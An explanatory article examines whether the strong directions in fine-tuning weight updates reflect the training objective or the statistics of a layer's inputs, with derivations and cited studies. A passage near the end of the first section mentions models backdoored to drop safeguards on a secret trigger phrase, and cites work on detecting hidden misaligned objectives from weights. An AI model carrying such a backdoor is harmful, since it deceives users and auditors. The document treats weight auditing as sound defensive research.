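# Can weight differences from fine-tuning reveal the training objective, or only input statistics?

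## What is a fine-tuning weight difference, and what counts as its training objective?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. A developer starts from a language model that predicts text in general and trains it for a comparatively short time on narrower material, such as answers to instructions or pairs of better and worse replies. The result is a model of the same architecture whose internal numbers, the weights, have shifted. Most of the weights sit in matrices. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured 168 of them in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. Subtracting the old version of a matrix from the new one gives the weight difference, or update:

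$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

Anyone who holds both sets of weights can compute $\Delta W$ without running the model or seeing any training data. A few directions often account for an outsized share of it, and several researchers hope to read from those directions what the developer trained the model to do. But the directions may instead reflect the vectors that pass through the layer during training. Those vectors also vary mostly along a few directions, and training can copy that pattern into the weights whatever the developer was rewarding. Distinguishing the two explanations requires being precise about what a layer does and what "objective" means.

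### Layers and the residual stream

A linear layer multiplies an input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$ and returns $y = Wx$. The vectors passed between layers are called activations, and each token (a word or a fragment of a word) has one at each layer. After fine-tuning, the same input gives $Wx + \Delta W x$, so the layer's output changes by $\Delta W x$. If no input has a component along some direction, the part of $\Delta W$ that acts on that direction has no effect on the output.

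In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token has one long vector that passes from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers, process each token separately. Every layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds a linear projection of its result back to the stream.

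That arrangement gives two kinds of matrix. Read matrices, namely the query and key matrices, take their input from the stream and together determine the attention weights between tokens. Write matrices, namely the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection, add their output to the stream. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) puts the value matrix and the MLP's input matrices in a separate group of "internal reads", because they take input from the stream but affect it again only through a later write matrix. The stream is therefore on the input side of $\Delta W$ for a read matrix and on the output side for a write matrix.

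The activation covariance summarises a layer's inputs. For $N$ input vectors it is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} x_t x_t^\top,$$

where $x_t x_t^\top$, the outer product of a vector with itself, is the matrix of all products of pairs of its entries. For any direction $q$ of length one, $q^\top \Sigma q$ is the average squared size of the inputs along $q$, and the leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the directions where that average is largest. Strictly this is a second moment. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, subtract the mean input first, as the textbook definition of covariance requires. The choice matters when all inputs share a large common offset, because that offset then dominates the second moment and drops out of the covariance proper.

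Real activations are spread very unevenly across directions. At the attention inputs of OLMo-2-1B, an open model whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, Ruscio and Thompson found 30 to 42 percent of the activations' total squared size in 50 directions. An even spread would put 2.4 percent in any 50 directions.

### Singular vectors, by way of a small example

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple pieces, each of which responds to one input direction and produces one output direction:

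$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

The $v_i$ are the right singular vectors and the $u_i$ the left singular vectors. All have length one, and each family is mutually perpendicular. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the pair. Take

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix maps the input $(1,1)$ to $(6,0)$ and the equally long input $(1,-1)$ to $(0,2)$. So the stronger pair has $v_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $u_1 = (1,0)$, with $\sigma_1 = 3\sqrt2 \approx 4.24$. The weaker pair has $v_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $u_2 = (0,1)$, with $\sigma_2 = \sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The squared entries of the matrix add up to 20, and the stronger pair accounts for 18 of that. So although the matrix has rank 2, the maximum for its shape, 90 percent of its squared size lies in one direction.

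In a layer, a right singular vector of $\Delta W$ describes which inputs trigger a change, and the matching left singular vector describes what the change adds to the output. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) try to find trained behaviours directly in $\Delta W$. Write matrices output to the residual stream, so they use the left singular vectors of those matrices. Query and key matrices read from it, so their right singular vectors are the ones in the residual stream. $\Delta W$ and $-\Delta W$ have the same singular values and, up to sign, the same singular vectors, so you can't tell from a list of strong directions whether fine-tuning pushed the model towards a behaviour or equally far away from it.

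### SFT, DPO and LoRA

Three training methods come up constantly in this literature.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with written answers. *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025) defines the usual SFT loss as the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the ground-truth answers. This loss is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability, so training makes the given answers more likely.

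Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a dispreferred reply $y_l$. For any reply $y$ to that prompt, let $g(y)$ be the log-probability that the model in training gives the reply, minus the log-probability that a frozen reference model (usually the model before DPO began) gives it. The loss for one such pair is then

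$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is here the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. A training step raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, with more force on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the update and works with either loss. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the original matrix and train only two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that $\Delta W = BA$. If $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, the rank of $\Delta W$ cannot exceed $r$, which may be 8 even when $\Delta W$ has thousands of rows.

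The low rank of a LoRA update is therefore not a finding, because the developer chose it beforehand. Hu and colleagues justified the choice by hypothesizing that the change a model needs has a low "intrinsic rank". The good performance of their adapters supports the idea that a low-rank change is enough, but it doesn't show that unrestricted training produces one. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) reports the ranks of full fine-tuning updates in two released instruction-following models, gemma-2b-it and mistral-7b-it. The updates to every matrix except gemma's token embedding had full or nearly full rank. As the 2×2 example shows, a full-rank update can still be strongly concentrated in some directions, so these measurements don't show how unevenly the updates are spread.

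### What lies between two checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and $\Delta W$ is the sum of all the weight changes between two checkpoints. Developers commonly run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and these stages can change the weights by very different amounts. In the open model OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that SFT changed the weights by 9.8 percent of their size, while DPO and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than half a percent. The difference between the base and final models therefore comes almost entirely from SFT. To avoid this, Ruscio and Thompson subtract the SFT checkpoint from the DPO checkpoint wherever both are public.

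The subtraction also has to use the checkpoint that fine-tuning started from. The obvious base for OLMo 2's 1B SFT model is the main version of the released base model, but Altaf measured a cosine similarity of 0.00 between their weights, so the two do not share even a random starting point. The actual parent was a mid-training checkpoint on a separate branch of the release. The difference between the two unrelated models still looked like a fine-tuning update, with a similar concentration in its strongest directions. An auditor who checked only how concentrated $\Delta W$ is would therefore miss the mistake, but comparing the two sets of weights directly catches it.

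### What "how a model was trained" includes

A description of a training run has at least five parts:

- the loss function, meaning the formula that scores the model's output, including the choice of which tokens count towards the score
- the targets or labels, meaning the correct next tokens in SFT, or the marks in DPO that record which reply is preferred
- the inputs, meaning the text the model processes and hence the vectors each layer receives
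- the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, together with settings such as the learning rate
- the amount of training, in tokens and in steps.

Here, the training objective means the loss function together with the targets or labels. The inputs, optimiser and amount of training also affect $\Delta W$, so an experiment about the objective should hold them constant.

It is hard to change the training objective while keeping everything else the same. Altaf gave several fine-tunes the same number of training tokens, but Python files are long, so the runs on code took about 700 optimiser steps against roughly 1,850 for SFT. Matching the steps instead required 2.5 to 2.7 times as many code tokens, so no single control could match both. Ruscio and Thompson trained three branches from a common starting point, with the same optimiser, batch size and number of steps. One branch continued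 text prediction on Wikipedia articles, one used SFT on preferred replies, and one used DPO. The Wikipedia and SFT branches use essentially the same loss on different text, so a difference between them may reflect the text as much as the objective.

Researchers use "training objective" even more loosely. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) compares DPO runs that have the same loss and settings but take their reversed preferences from either the harmlessness or the helpfulness part of a dataset. Paul calls these two training objectives. The labels do mean different things in the two cases, but the prompts and replies also differ, so the comparison changes both the objective and the inputs.

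*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that an automated investigator, given the differences between two models' activations, identified the "broad finetuning objective" of 91 percent of the test models. But the investigator drew on information about the domain of the fine-tuning data, and a grade of 2 or higher counted as success on a five-point scale where 1 meant no correct information. Learning that a model was trained on texts about baking is useful, but it doesn't show whether training rewarded true or false statements about baking.

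"Objective" can also mean a goal that the trained model itself pursues. Gupta (2026) uses the word this way in *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment* when asking whether a model carries "a hidden, misaligned objective". A model's goals may differ from what its training rewarded, so even a perfect reconstruction of the loss and labels would not answer Gupta's question.

### Answer tokens are targets and inputs at once

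In image classification, inputs and targets are cleanly separated. The network receives a picture, and the label enters only the loss, so an experimenter can replace every label with a random one without changing the images, as Maennel and colleagues did.

A language model does not allow the same split. Hu and colleagues write the standard training goal as maximising

$$\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

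where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the answer token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the answer tokens before it. Each answer token is the target at its own position and then part of the input for every later position. Suppose the prompt is "Is the bridge safe?" and the training answer changes from "Yes, you can cross" to "No, it may collapse". The target after the question mark changes from "Yes" to "No", which is a change in the objective. From the next position onwards the model also processes different words, so the layers receive different vectors and $\Sigma$ changes too. Only the last token of a sequence is purely a target, because the model never has to predict anything after it.

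Rewriting the answers in an SFT dataset is therefore not a clean test of the objective, and neither is scrambling the text. Altaf trained models on Wikipedia articles with the words of each article in random order, which removes nearly everything there is to learn beyond word frequencies. But the shuffled words are also the inputs, so this control changes both the objective and the input statistics.

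Swapping $y_w$ and $y_l$ in a DPO pair reverses which reply the loss favours, but the model still processes exactly the same text. Altaf swapped the replies in a random half of the pairs, so that no consistent preference remained. That run is a matched control, meaning a second fine-tune that keeps the inputs and the training recipe but changes or destroys the objective. The match is exact only at the start of training. Once the weights of the two runs diverge, the same text produces somewhat different activations in the deeper layers.

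Reinforcement learning from human feedback links the training objective and the input statistics more closely, because the model generates its own text during training. It learns to generate more of the text that receives high reward, and that text then passes through its layers as input.

### Two readings of a concentrated update

Suppose an auditor decomposes $\Delta W$ for some layer and finds one direction far stronger than the rest.

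The objective reading is that the direction is strong because training repeatedly pushed the model towards one change in behaviour. Zhong and Ragunathan take roughly this view, and treat the leading singular vectors as signs of newly acquired behaviours. Gupta bases a statistical test on a more specific hypothesis, that a misaligned fine-tune concentrates its change in a few directions while a harmless one of equal size spreads its change across many. Gupta says explicitly that this hypothesis needs testing and that the mathematics does not establish it.

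On the input reading, the direction was already strong in $\Sigma$. Each training example changes the weights by a product of the layer's input and an error signal from the loss, so a direction common to most inputs recurs in the sum whatever the error signal is. Ruscio and Thompson argue for this account for query and key matrices. Outside language models, Maennel and colleagues proved that when a network trains from scratch on Gaussian inputs with random labels, which carry no information about the inputs, the principal directions of its first-layer weights line up with those of the data. But their theorem concerns whole weight matrices in new networks, and a fine-tuning update to a transformer might behave differently.

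Scrambling the labels while keeping the inputs fixed should show whether the weight update is concentrated because of the objective or because of the inputs. If the objective is responsible, the strong direction should weaken or move, since the examples no longer train the model consistently towards anything. If the inputs are responsible, an equally concentrated update should appear along much the same input directions, even though the model has learned nothing useful.

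Random labels still give a network something to memorise, and memorising may produce strong directions of its own, so concentration that persists under random labels would not rule out the objective reading. A change in the directions would be stronger evidence than a change in the amount of concentration. Both readings could also be right about the same matrix, with the inputs fixing the right singular vectors and the labels shaping the left ones. An experiment that reports only singular values would miss this.

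This matters most to someone who has two checkpoints but no training records, which is a common position. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025, and developers often release weights without the full training data. In such cases, testing a model's behaviour can miss what fine-tuning changed. If someone has trained a model to drop its safeguards when a prompt contains a secret phrase, an auditor who does not know the phrase is unlikely to type it. The weights contain the change whether or not anyone finds the phrase, so $\Delta W$ is worth examining.

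Suppose one developer trains a model to refuse questions about making weapons, and another trains a model to answer them. Both models process the same questions many times. If the strong directions of a weight update mostly reflect the training inputs, weapons-related directions could stand out in both models, and an auditor who interprets them as the training objective would flag both models as dangerous, including the safe one.

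## Why do updates follow the directions of the inputs?

The two weapons models could share strong directions because training multiplies every error signal by an input. A short calculation shows where the inputs and the objective each enter the weight change.

### The gradient of a single layer

At token $t$ a linear layer receives $x_t$ and returns $y_t = Wx_t$. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss and let

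$$\delta_t = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_t}$$

be the upstream gradient. Its $i$-th entry is the rate at which the loss rises when the $i$-th output rises. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies the $j$-th entry of the input, and the layer adds the product to the $i$-th output. By the chain rule, token $t$ contributes $\delta_{t,i}\,x_{t,j}$ to the derivative for that weight, so the whole gradient is

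$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top .$$

Each token adds an outer product whose rows are multiples of $x_t$ and whose columns are multiples of $\delta_t$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ sums these products over all training steps $k$:

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_k \sum_t \delta_t^{(k)} x_t^{(k)\top}.$$

If a vector $v$ is perpendicular to every input that the layer received, then every $x_t^{(k)\top} v$ is zero and so is $\Delta W v$. The row space of $\Delta W$ therefore lies in the span of the inputs. Similarly, its column space lies in the span of the upstream gradients. The residual-stream side of the update therefore comes from the activations for a query or key matrix, but from the upstream gradients for a matrix that writes to the stream. Ruscio and Thompson base their account of the two kinds of matrix on this difference.

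At any one step, the objective affects the update only through $\delta_t$. In next-token prediction, this signal starts at the unembedding $W_U$, the matrix that turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry. If $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at the unembedding's input is $W_U^\top(p - e_y)$. Backpropagation carries this signal to the earlier layers. DPO reverses its sign on the tokens of the dispreferred reply. At the first DPO step, when the model still equals its reference, swapping the two replies in every pair flips the sign of every $\delta_t$ and changes nothing else. This negates the gradient, so the opposite objective gives the same strong directions.

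In a language model the span of the inputs rules out very little. A fine-tune can pass millions of tokens through a stream of a few thousand dimensions, so the inputs will normally span every direction. It matters more how much of the update falls along each one. For a direction $q$ of length one,

$$(\nabla_W \mathcal{L})\,q = \sum_t \delta_t\,(x_t^\top q).$$

The terms of the gradient sum are large where the inputs are large, but they can still cancel. Suppose a layer has one output and receives two tokens, with inputs $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ and upstream gradients $1$ and $-1$. The first coordinate accounts for 99 percent of the inputs' squared size, but the gradient is $(10,1) - (10,-1) = (0,2)$, which has no component along that coordinate. A strong input direction can therefore be a strong update direction only if the terms do not cancel along it.

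All this is exact for plain gradient descent on a full matrix. Weight decay adds a multiple of the current weights to each update. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so real updates follow the activations less closely. In LoRA, the rows of $\Delta W = BA$ are linear combinations of the rows of $A$. The rows of $A$ normally start as random numbers, so $\Delta W$ can include directions that no input had.

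### The linear case in full

For a single linear layer with squared loss, you can work out how much of the update each direction receives at every moment of training. The loss is $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Wx - y\rVert^2$, where $y$ is now the target. The matrices $X$ and $Y$ hold the inputs and targets as columns. If the inverse exists, the weights that minimise the loss are $YX^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}$. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard result as the starting point for deeper linear networks. Let $M$, the needed change, be the minimising weights minus the starting weights. In this model, $M$ stands for the objective.

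The gradient is $\mathbb{E}[(Wx-y)x^\top]$, which works out to $(\Delta W - M)\Sigma$. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with time $t$ equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. It gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Delta W = (M - \Delta W)\,\Sigma, \qquad \Delta W(0) = 0,$$

and the solution is

$$\Delta W(t) = M\left(I - e^{-t\Sigma}\right).$$

The matrix $e^{-t\Sigma}$ has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$, with $e^{-t\lambda}$ in place of each eigenvalue $\lambda$. So along an eigenvector $q_i$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$,

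$$\Delta W(t)\,q_i = \left(1 - e^{-t\lambda_i}\right) M q_i .$$

The factor in brackets is the fraction of the needed change that training has completed along $q_i$. Early in training, while $t\lambda_i$ is small, the factor is about $t\lambda_i$, so $\Delta W \approx tM\Sigma$. Later it approaches 1 in every direction where the inputs have any variance, but it stays at 0 where $\lambda_i = 0$. At convergence, $\Delta W$ therefore equals $M$ in the directions where the inputs vary and is zero in the others.

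Suppose a layer has 1,000 input directions, with variance 100 along the first and 1 along each of the others. Suppose also that $M$ has no preferred direction, so $\lVert Mq_i\rVert$ is the same for all 1,000. The table gives the first direction's share of the update's energy (the sum of squared entries of $\Delta W$).

| Training time $t$ | Change completed along the top direction | Change completed along each other direction | Top direction's share of the energy |
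|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 1.0% | 80% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 63% | 0.25% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

The top direction has only 9 percent of the total input variance (100 out of 1,099) but accounts for 90 percent of the early update's energy. The early change along each direction is proportional to its variance, and energy is the square of the change, so the top direction contributes 10,000 against 999 for all the others together. An auditor would find one overwhelming direction in $\Delta W$ at the first checkpoint and none at the last, even though the objective is the same in every row of the table.

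In this model, input variance only amplifies changes that the targets require. If the targets required no change along the top direction, $Mq_1$ would be zero, and the update would have no component along that direction at any time, however large the variance.

Some real fine-tunes seem to be early in this sense. *Model Merging* (2026) shows that after one epoch of gradient descent, taken as a single step over the whole dataset, the weight difference is exactly the negative gradient times the learning rate. Over more epochs, the discrepancy is of order $\eta^2$. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) reports that the gradients from the first five epochs keep a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient from the first. In the example above, this similarity has dropped to 0.66 by $t = 0.02$, when the top direction is 86 percent complete. A similarity above 0.8 over five epochs therefore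 suggests that even the strong directions were still incomplete. But the experiments in *Model Merging* are on vision benchmarks, and a language model that takes many more steps could be further along.

The pattern persists with a second layer. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) analyses two-layer linear networks on inputs with one unusually strong direction. The weights first grow quickly along the correlation between inputs and target. If the target is a linear function with coefficients $\beta$, this correlation is $\Sigma\beta$, which combines inputs and objective in the same way as $M\Sigma$. The weights grow along a second direction, in the plane of $\Sigma\beta$ and $\beta$, only in a later phase, and the rate again depends on the input covariance.

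### Two explanations for one update

Early in training $\Delta W$ depends on $M$ and $\Sigma$ only through their product, and a product does not determine its factors. Let $Q$ be any invertible covariance and define a different needed change, $M' = M\Sigma Q^{-1}$. Then

$$tM'Q = tM\Sigma Q^{-1}Q = tM\Sigma,$$

so a task that requires $M'$ on inputs with covariance $Q$ produces the same early update as a task that requires $M$ on inputs with covariance $\Sigma$. With $Q = I$, the inputs have equal variance everywhere and $M' = M\Sigma$. In the example, this second task needs a change 100 times larger along the top direction than along any other. An auditor with $\Delta W$ alone can't tell whether the training text was lopsided and the task was not, or the reverse.

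Even exact measurements of the weights at a single checkpoint cannot separate the input covariance from the change the task requires. At any finite $t$, the auditor can propose any invertible covariance $Q$, and a required change of $M' = \Delta W(t)\,(I - e^{-tQ})^{-1}$ will reproduce the observed update. A series of checkpoints would help, because it would show when growth slows. If the inputs have variance 100 along the top direction, growth there slows at about $t = 0.01$. If the inputs are even and the task needs a hundredfold change, growth continues until about $t = 1$. Knowing the true covariance $\Sigma$ would also help, since the auditor could divide it out. The auditor can estimate a covariance by running the base model on other text, but doesn't have the training text.

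If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the update approaches $M$ as training converges, so unequal variances no longer distort it. However, the time needed along each direction is proportional to $1/\lambda_i$. In the example, the ordinary directions take 100 times as long as the top one, and we can't tell from $\Delta W$ alone whether training ran long enough. The update stays at zero along directions with no variance, so two tasks that differ only on inputs that never occurred produce identical weights.

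Even at convergence, $M$ itself depends on the inputs whenever the task isn't linear. Suppose the targets follow $y = x^2$ and the layer can only fit a line through the origin. The best slope is 0.75 if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 1.5 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 2, even though the targets follow the same rule. Different targets can also give the same $M$. For example, adding random noise that is uncorrelated with the inputs changes every target but not the best fit. So even a perfect recovery of $M$ would give only the change that training needed to make in this layer, and many combinations of loss and labels may need that same change.

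### Why activations have a few strong directions

The argument so far matters in practice because the inputs to real layers are unevenly spread across directions. One reason is that many networks use a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs have a positive average. Suppose a layer has $m$ units and each receives a standard normal number. After ReLU, the average output of a unit is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$ and its average square is $1/2$. The vector of averages has squared length $m/(2\pi)$, and the total second moment is $m/2$. The direction of the mean therefore has at least $1/\pi$, or about 32 percent, of the total for any $m$.

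In *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) prove general versions of this using the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value. A matrix with one dominant direction has a stable rank near 1, and the ReLU calculation gives at most $\pi$. They show that, at random initialisation, the activations entering a transformer's attention and MLP layers have a stable rank that does not grow with the width of the model or the length of the text. They also measured a small NanoGPT-type language model throughout training and found that the stable rank of its MLP activations stayed far below the maximum of 3,072.

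Uneven word frequencies also contribute. Before a transformer embeds its tokens, each one is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the second moment along a token's coordinate is that token's frequency. Davis and Drusvyatskiy found that these raw indicator vectors have a stable rank of about 26, which corresponds to the most common token making up roughly 4 percent of the text.

Gated nonlinearities are an exception. SwiGLU, the usual choice in recent open models, multiplies two separate projections of the input. At random initialisation the second projection averages to zero independently of the first, so the product has almost no mean, and Davis and Drusvyatskiy find that the stable rank then grows in proportion to the width. This result applies only to the start of training. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026)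 tracks the activations of Qwen3-0.6B during pretraining and finds that the mean grew relative to the total, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Late in training, at the MLP input of a deep layer, the mean vector had a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99 with the top singular direction. So the strongest input direction in that layer was essentially an offset that almost every token shared.

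What does a shared offset do to an update? Cao and colleagues split the gradient exactly. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{\delta}$ for the averages over $N$ tokens,

$$\sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top = \sum_t (\delta_t - \bar{\delta})(x_t - \bar{x})^\top + N\,\bar{\delta}\,\bar{x}^\top .$$

The offset contributes a single rank-one term, whose strength depends on the average upstream gradient $\bar{\delta}$. If that average is zero, the offset contributes nothing, however large it is. This happens, for example, in a layer with a trainable bias that has settled, because the gradient for the bias is exactly $N\bar{\delta}$. Cao and colleagues found a weaker mean in the output gradients than in the activations, so the offset may not appear in the update at full strength.

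A different kind of spike comes from a handful of tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations, which occur in a few coordinates of a few tokens and can exceed the usual scale by several orders of magnitude. In the Llama and Qwen models studied, one or two early blocks inject these values, mainly through the MLP, which in Llama 2 7B responds roughly to the square of the input's component along one particular direction. The residual stream then carries the values forward until late blocks cancel them. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that training produces them because tokens that attract a lot of attention also gather strong gradients, and a large activation weakens the gradient that passes back through the normalisation step.

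*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two components explain 50 to 90 percent of the variance in those layers, while models without such activations need hundreds of components. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach absolute values of around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B.

However, values of 8,000 occur in the residual stream before normalisation, and a read matrix receives the stream only afterwards. The usual normalisation, RMSNorm, rescales each token's vector to the same length before applying a learned adjustment. If 1 percent of tokens have massive activations, those tokens then supply only about 1 percent of the total second moment. They still matter because, as Sun and colleagues show, normalisation turns them into nearly identical vectors, so their contributions all fall along one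 direction. But the inputs to a query matrix may be much less concentrated than measurements of the raw stream suggest.

All of these spikes exist before fine-tuning begins. Two developers who start from the same base model inherit the same offsets and massive activations, so any objective they choose acts on inputs that already contain those directions.

### Two terms in the gradient of a two-layer network

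With a nonlinearity in the network, the influence of the labels and the influence of a strong input direction become separate terms that one can compare in size. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, study a network with one hidden layer and a single output,

$$f(x) = \gamma\, a^\top h(Wx),$$

where $h$ is the nonlinearity, $a$ holds the fixed output weights and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. Each of the $n$ inputs has the form $x_i = b_i + \zeta z_i q$. Here $q$ is the spike direction, $z_i$ is a standard normal number, $\zeta^2$ is the variance of the spike and $b_i$ is the rest of the input. The residual $r_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, which for squared error is the prediction minus the target.

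The gradient is again a sum of outer products, now with upstream gradient $\tfrac{\gamma}{n} r_i\,(a \circ h'(Wx_i))$, where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Split the slope $h'(Wx_i)$ into its average $\mu$ and a fluctuation $c_i$, and multiply out the two sums. Three of the four resulting terms have rank one:

- the residual term, $\tfrac{\gamma}{n}(a\circ\mu)\left(\sum_i r_i b_i\right)^\top$, with the residual-weighted sum of the ordinary inputs on its input side
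- the input-spike term, $\tfrac{\gamma\zeta}{n}\left(\sum_i r_i z_i\,(a\circ c_i)\right)q^\top$, with $q$ on its input side
- a connecting term, $\tfrac{\gamma\zeta}{n}\left(\sum_i r_i z_i\right)(a\circ\mu)\,q^\top$, which has the output side of the residual term and the input side of the spike term.

The fourth term combines the fluctuations with the ordinary inputs. Sonthalia and colleagues prove that it is comparatively small under their conditions, which include normally distributed inputs and fewer examples than input dimensions. Among the three remaining terms, the connecting term shares a vector with each of the other two, so it can be combined with either of them into a single rank-one matrix. The gradient is therefore approximately a matrix of rank two at most.

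Their theorems describe the limit in which the number of examples $n$, the input dimension and the width all grow together. If the spike's variance is below order $\sqrt{n}$, the residual and connecting terms are enough to describe the gradient. Between $\sqrt{n}$ and $n$, the input-spike term can also become visible, and the gradient then has rank two. At order $n$ and above, the input side of the gradient follows $q$. Their simulations use 750 examples, so $\sqrt{n}$ is about 27. Even a small spike can dominate if the residuals correlate with the inputs' positions along it, because this correlation makes the connecting term larger.

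The residuals appear in all three terms, so the objective affects the input-spike term too. It affects only that term's strength and output side, because the input side is $q$ for any labels. An auditor who examines only the input side would miss the labels' effect on this term. In a fine-tune, the residuals would reflect the gap between the base model's predictions and the new targets, so a behaviour that the base model already had would leave little trace.

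Several choices unrelated to the labels change the strength of the residual term relative to the spike. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, which makes the fluctuations larger and the residual term weaker than with smooth nonlinearities. Adding random noise to the inputs strengthens the residual term relative to the spike, while penalizing the network's sensitivity to its weights weakens it. Strong weight decay can obscure both. In some simulations with a medium-sized spike, the gradient switched from the residual direction to $q$ during training, but the training loss decreased smoothly, with no visible change at the switch.

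Sonthalia and colleagues reproduced the pattern on real images. MNIST digits have a very strong spike, and the gradient followed it until added noise made the residual direction more prominent. For CIFAR-10, they used the 512-dimensional output of a pretrained image network, where the spike is weaker and the residual direction dominated. A strong sensitivity penalty, used as a regulariser, made the spike dominate instead, although the images and labels were unchanged. However, these are gradients of small networks with one output, and the theorems do not cover attention, many layers or gradients summed over thousands of steps.

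### Estimating the inputs from the weights

Some researchers use the dependence on inputs for model merging, which combines several fine-tunes of one base model into a single model. RegMean, a good merging method, requires the activation covariance $\Sigma$ of every layer on every task, but the data needed to compute it is usually unavailable. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) argued that a layer's weight difference approximately spans the same subspace as its inputs. Hameed, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation*, go further and use $\Delta W^\top \Delta W$ to estimate $\Sigma$, up to an unknown scale.

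Their theorem assumes full-batch gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. Multiplying out the sum of outer products gives

$$\Delta W^\top \Delta W = \eta^2 \sum_{k,k'} \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\!\left[\,x^{(k)} x'^{(k')\top}\,\big(\delta^{(k)\top}\delta'^{(k')}\big)\right],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the layer's inputs for two independently drawn examples, at steps $k$ and $k'$. Three approximations lead from here to $\Sigma$. The first keeps only the terms that pair an example with itself at the same step, which leaves a sum of $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top\lVert\delta\rVert^2]$ over the steps. The second treats the size of the upstream gradient as unrelated to the input, so that the average splits into $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\,\mathbb{E}[\lVert\delta\rVert^2]$. The third takes the covariance at the end of training to represent the covariance throughout. Hameed and colleagues measure the error of each approximation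 as an angle between matrices and prove

$$\angle\left(\Delta W^\top\Delta W,\ \Sigma\right) \le \epsilon^{\text{cross}} + \epsilon^{\text{corr}} + \epsilon^{\text{drift}}.$$

The bound follows from the triangle inequality and holds for any data, but it does not guarantee that the three errors are small, so their sizes have to be measured. When ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, was fine-tuned on eight image tasks, all three were relatively small, and drift was the smallest. The estimates were also consistently closer to the measured covariances than the identity matrix was. The theorem does not strictly apply to these models because they were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so the agreement is an empirical finding.

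*ACE-Merging* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar estimator with a shorter derivation. For squared loss in a linear layer, the gradient of one example is $2ex^\top$, where $e$ is the error. Its Gram matrix, the product of its transpose with itself, is $4\lVert e\rVert^2 xx^\top$, and the average of this matrix over examples is proportional to $\Sigma$ if the size of the error is unrelated to the direction of the input. But an update sums the gradients of many examples, so its Gram matrix also contains products between different examples. *ACE-Merging* has no term for these products, which the cross-term error of Hameed and colleagues measures.

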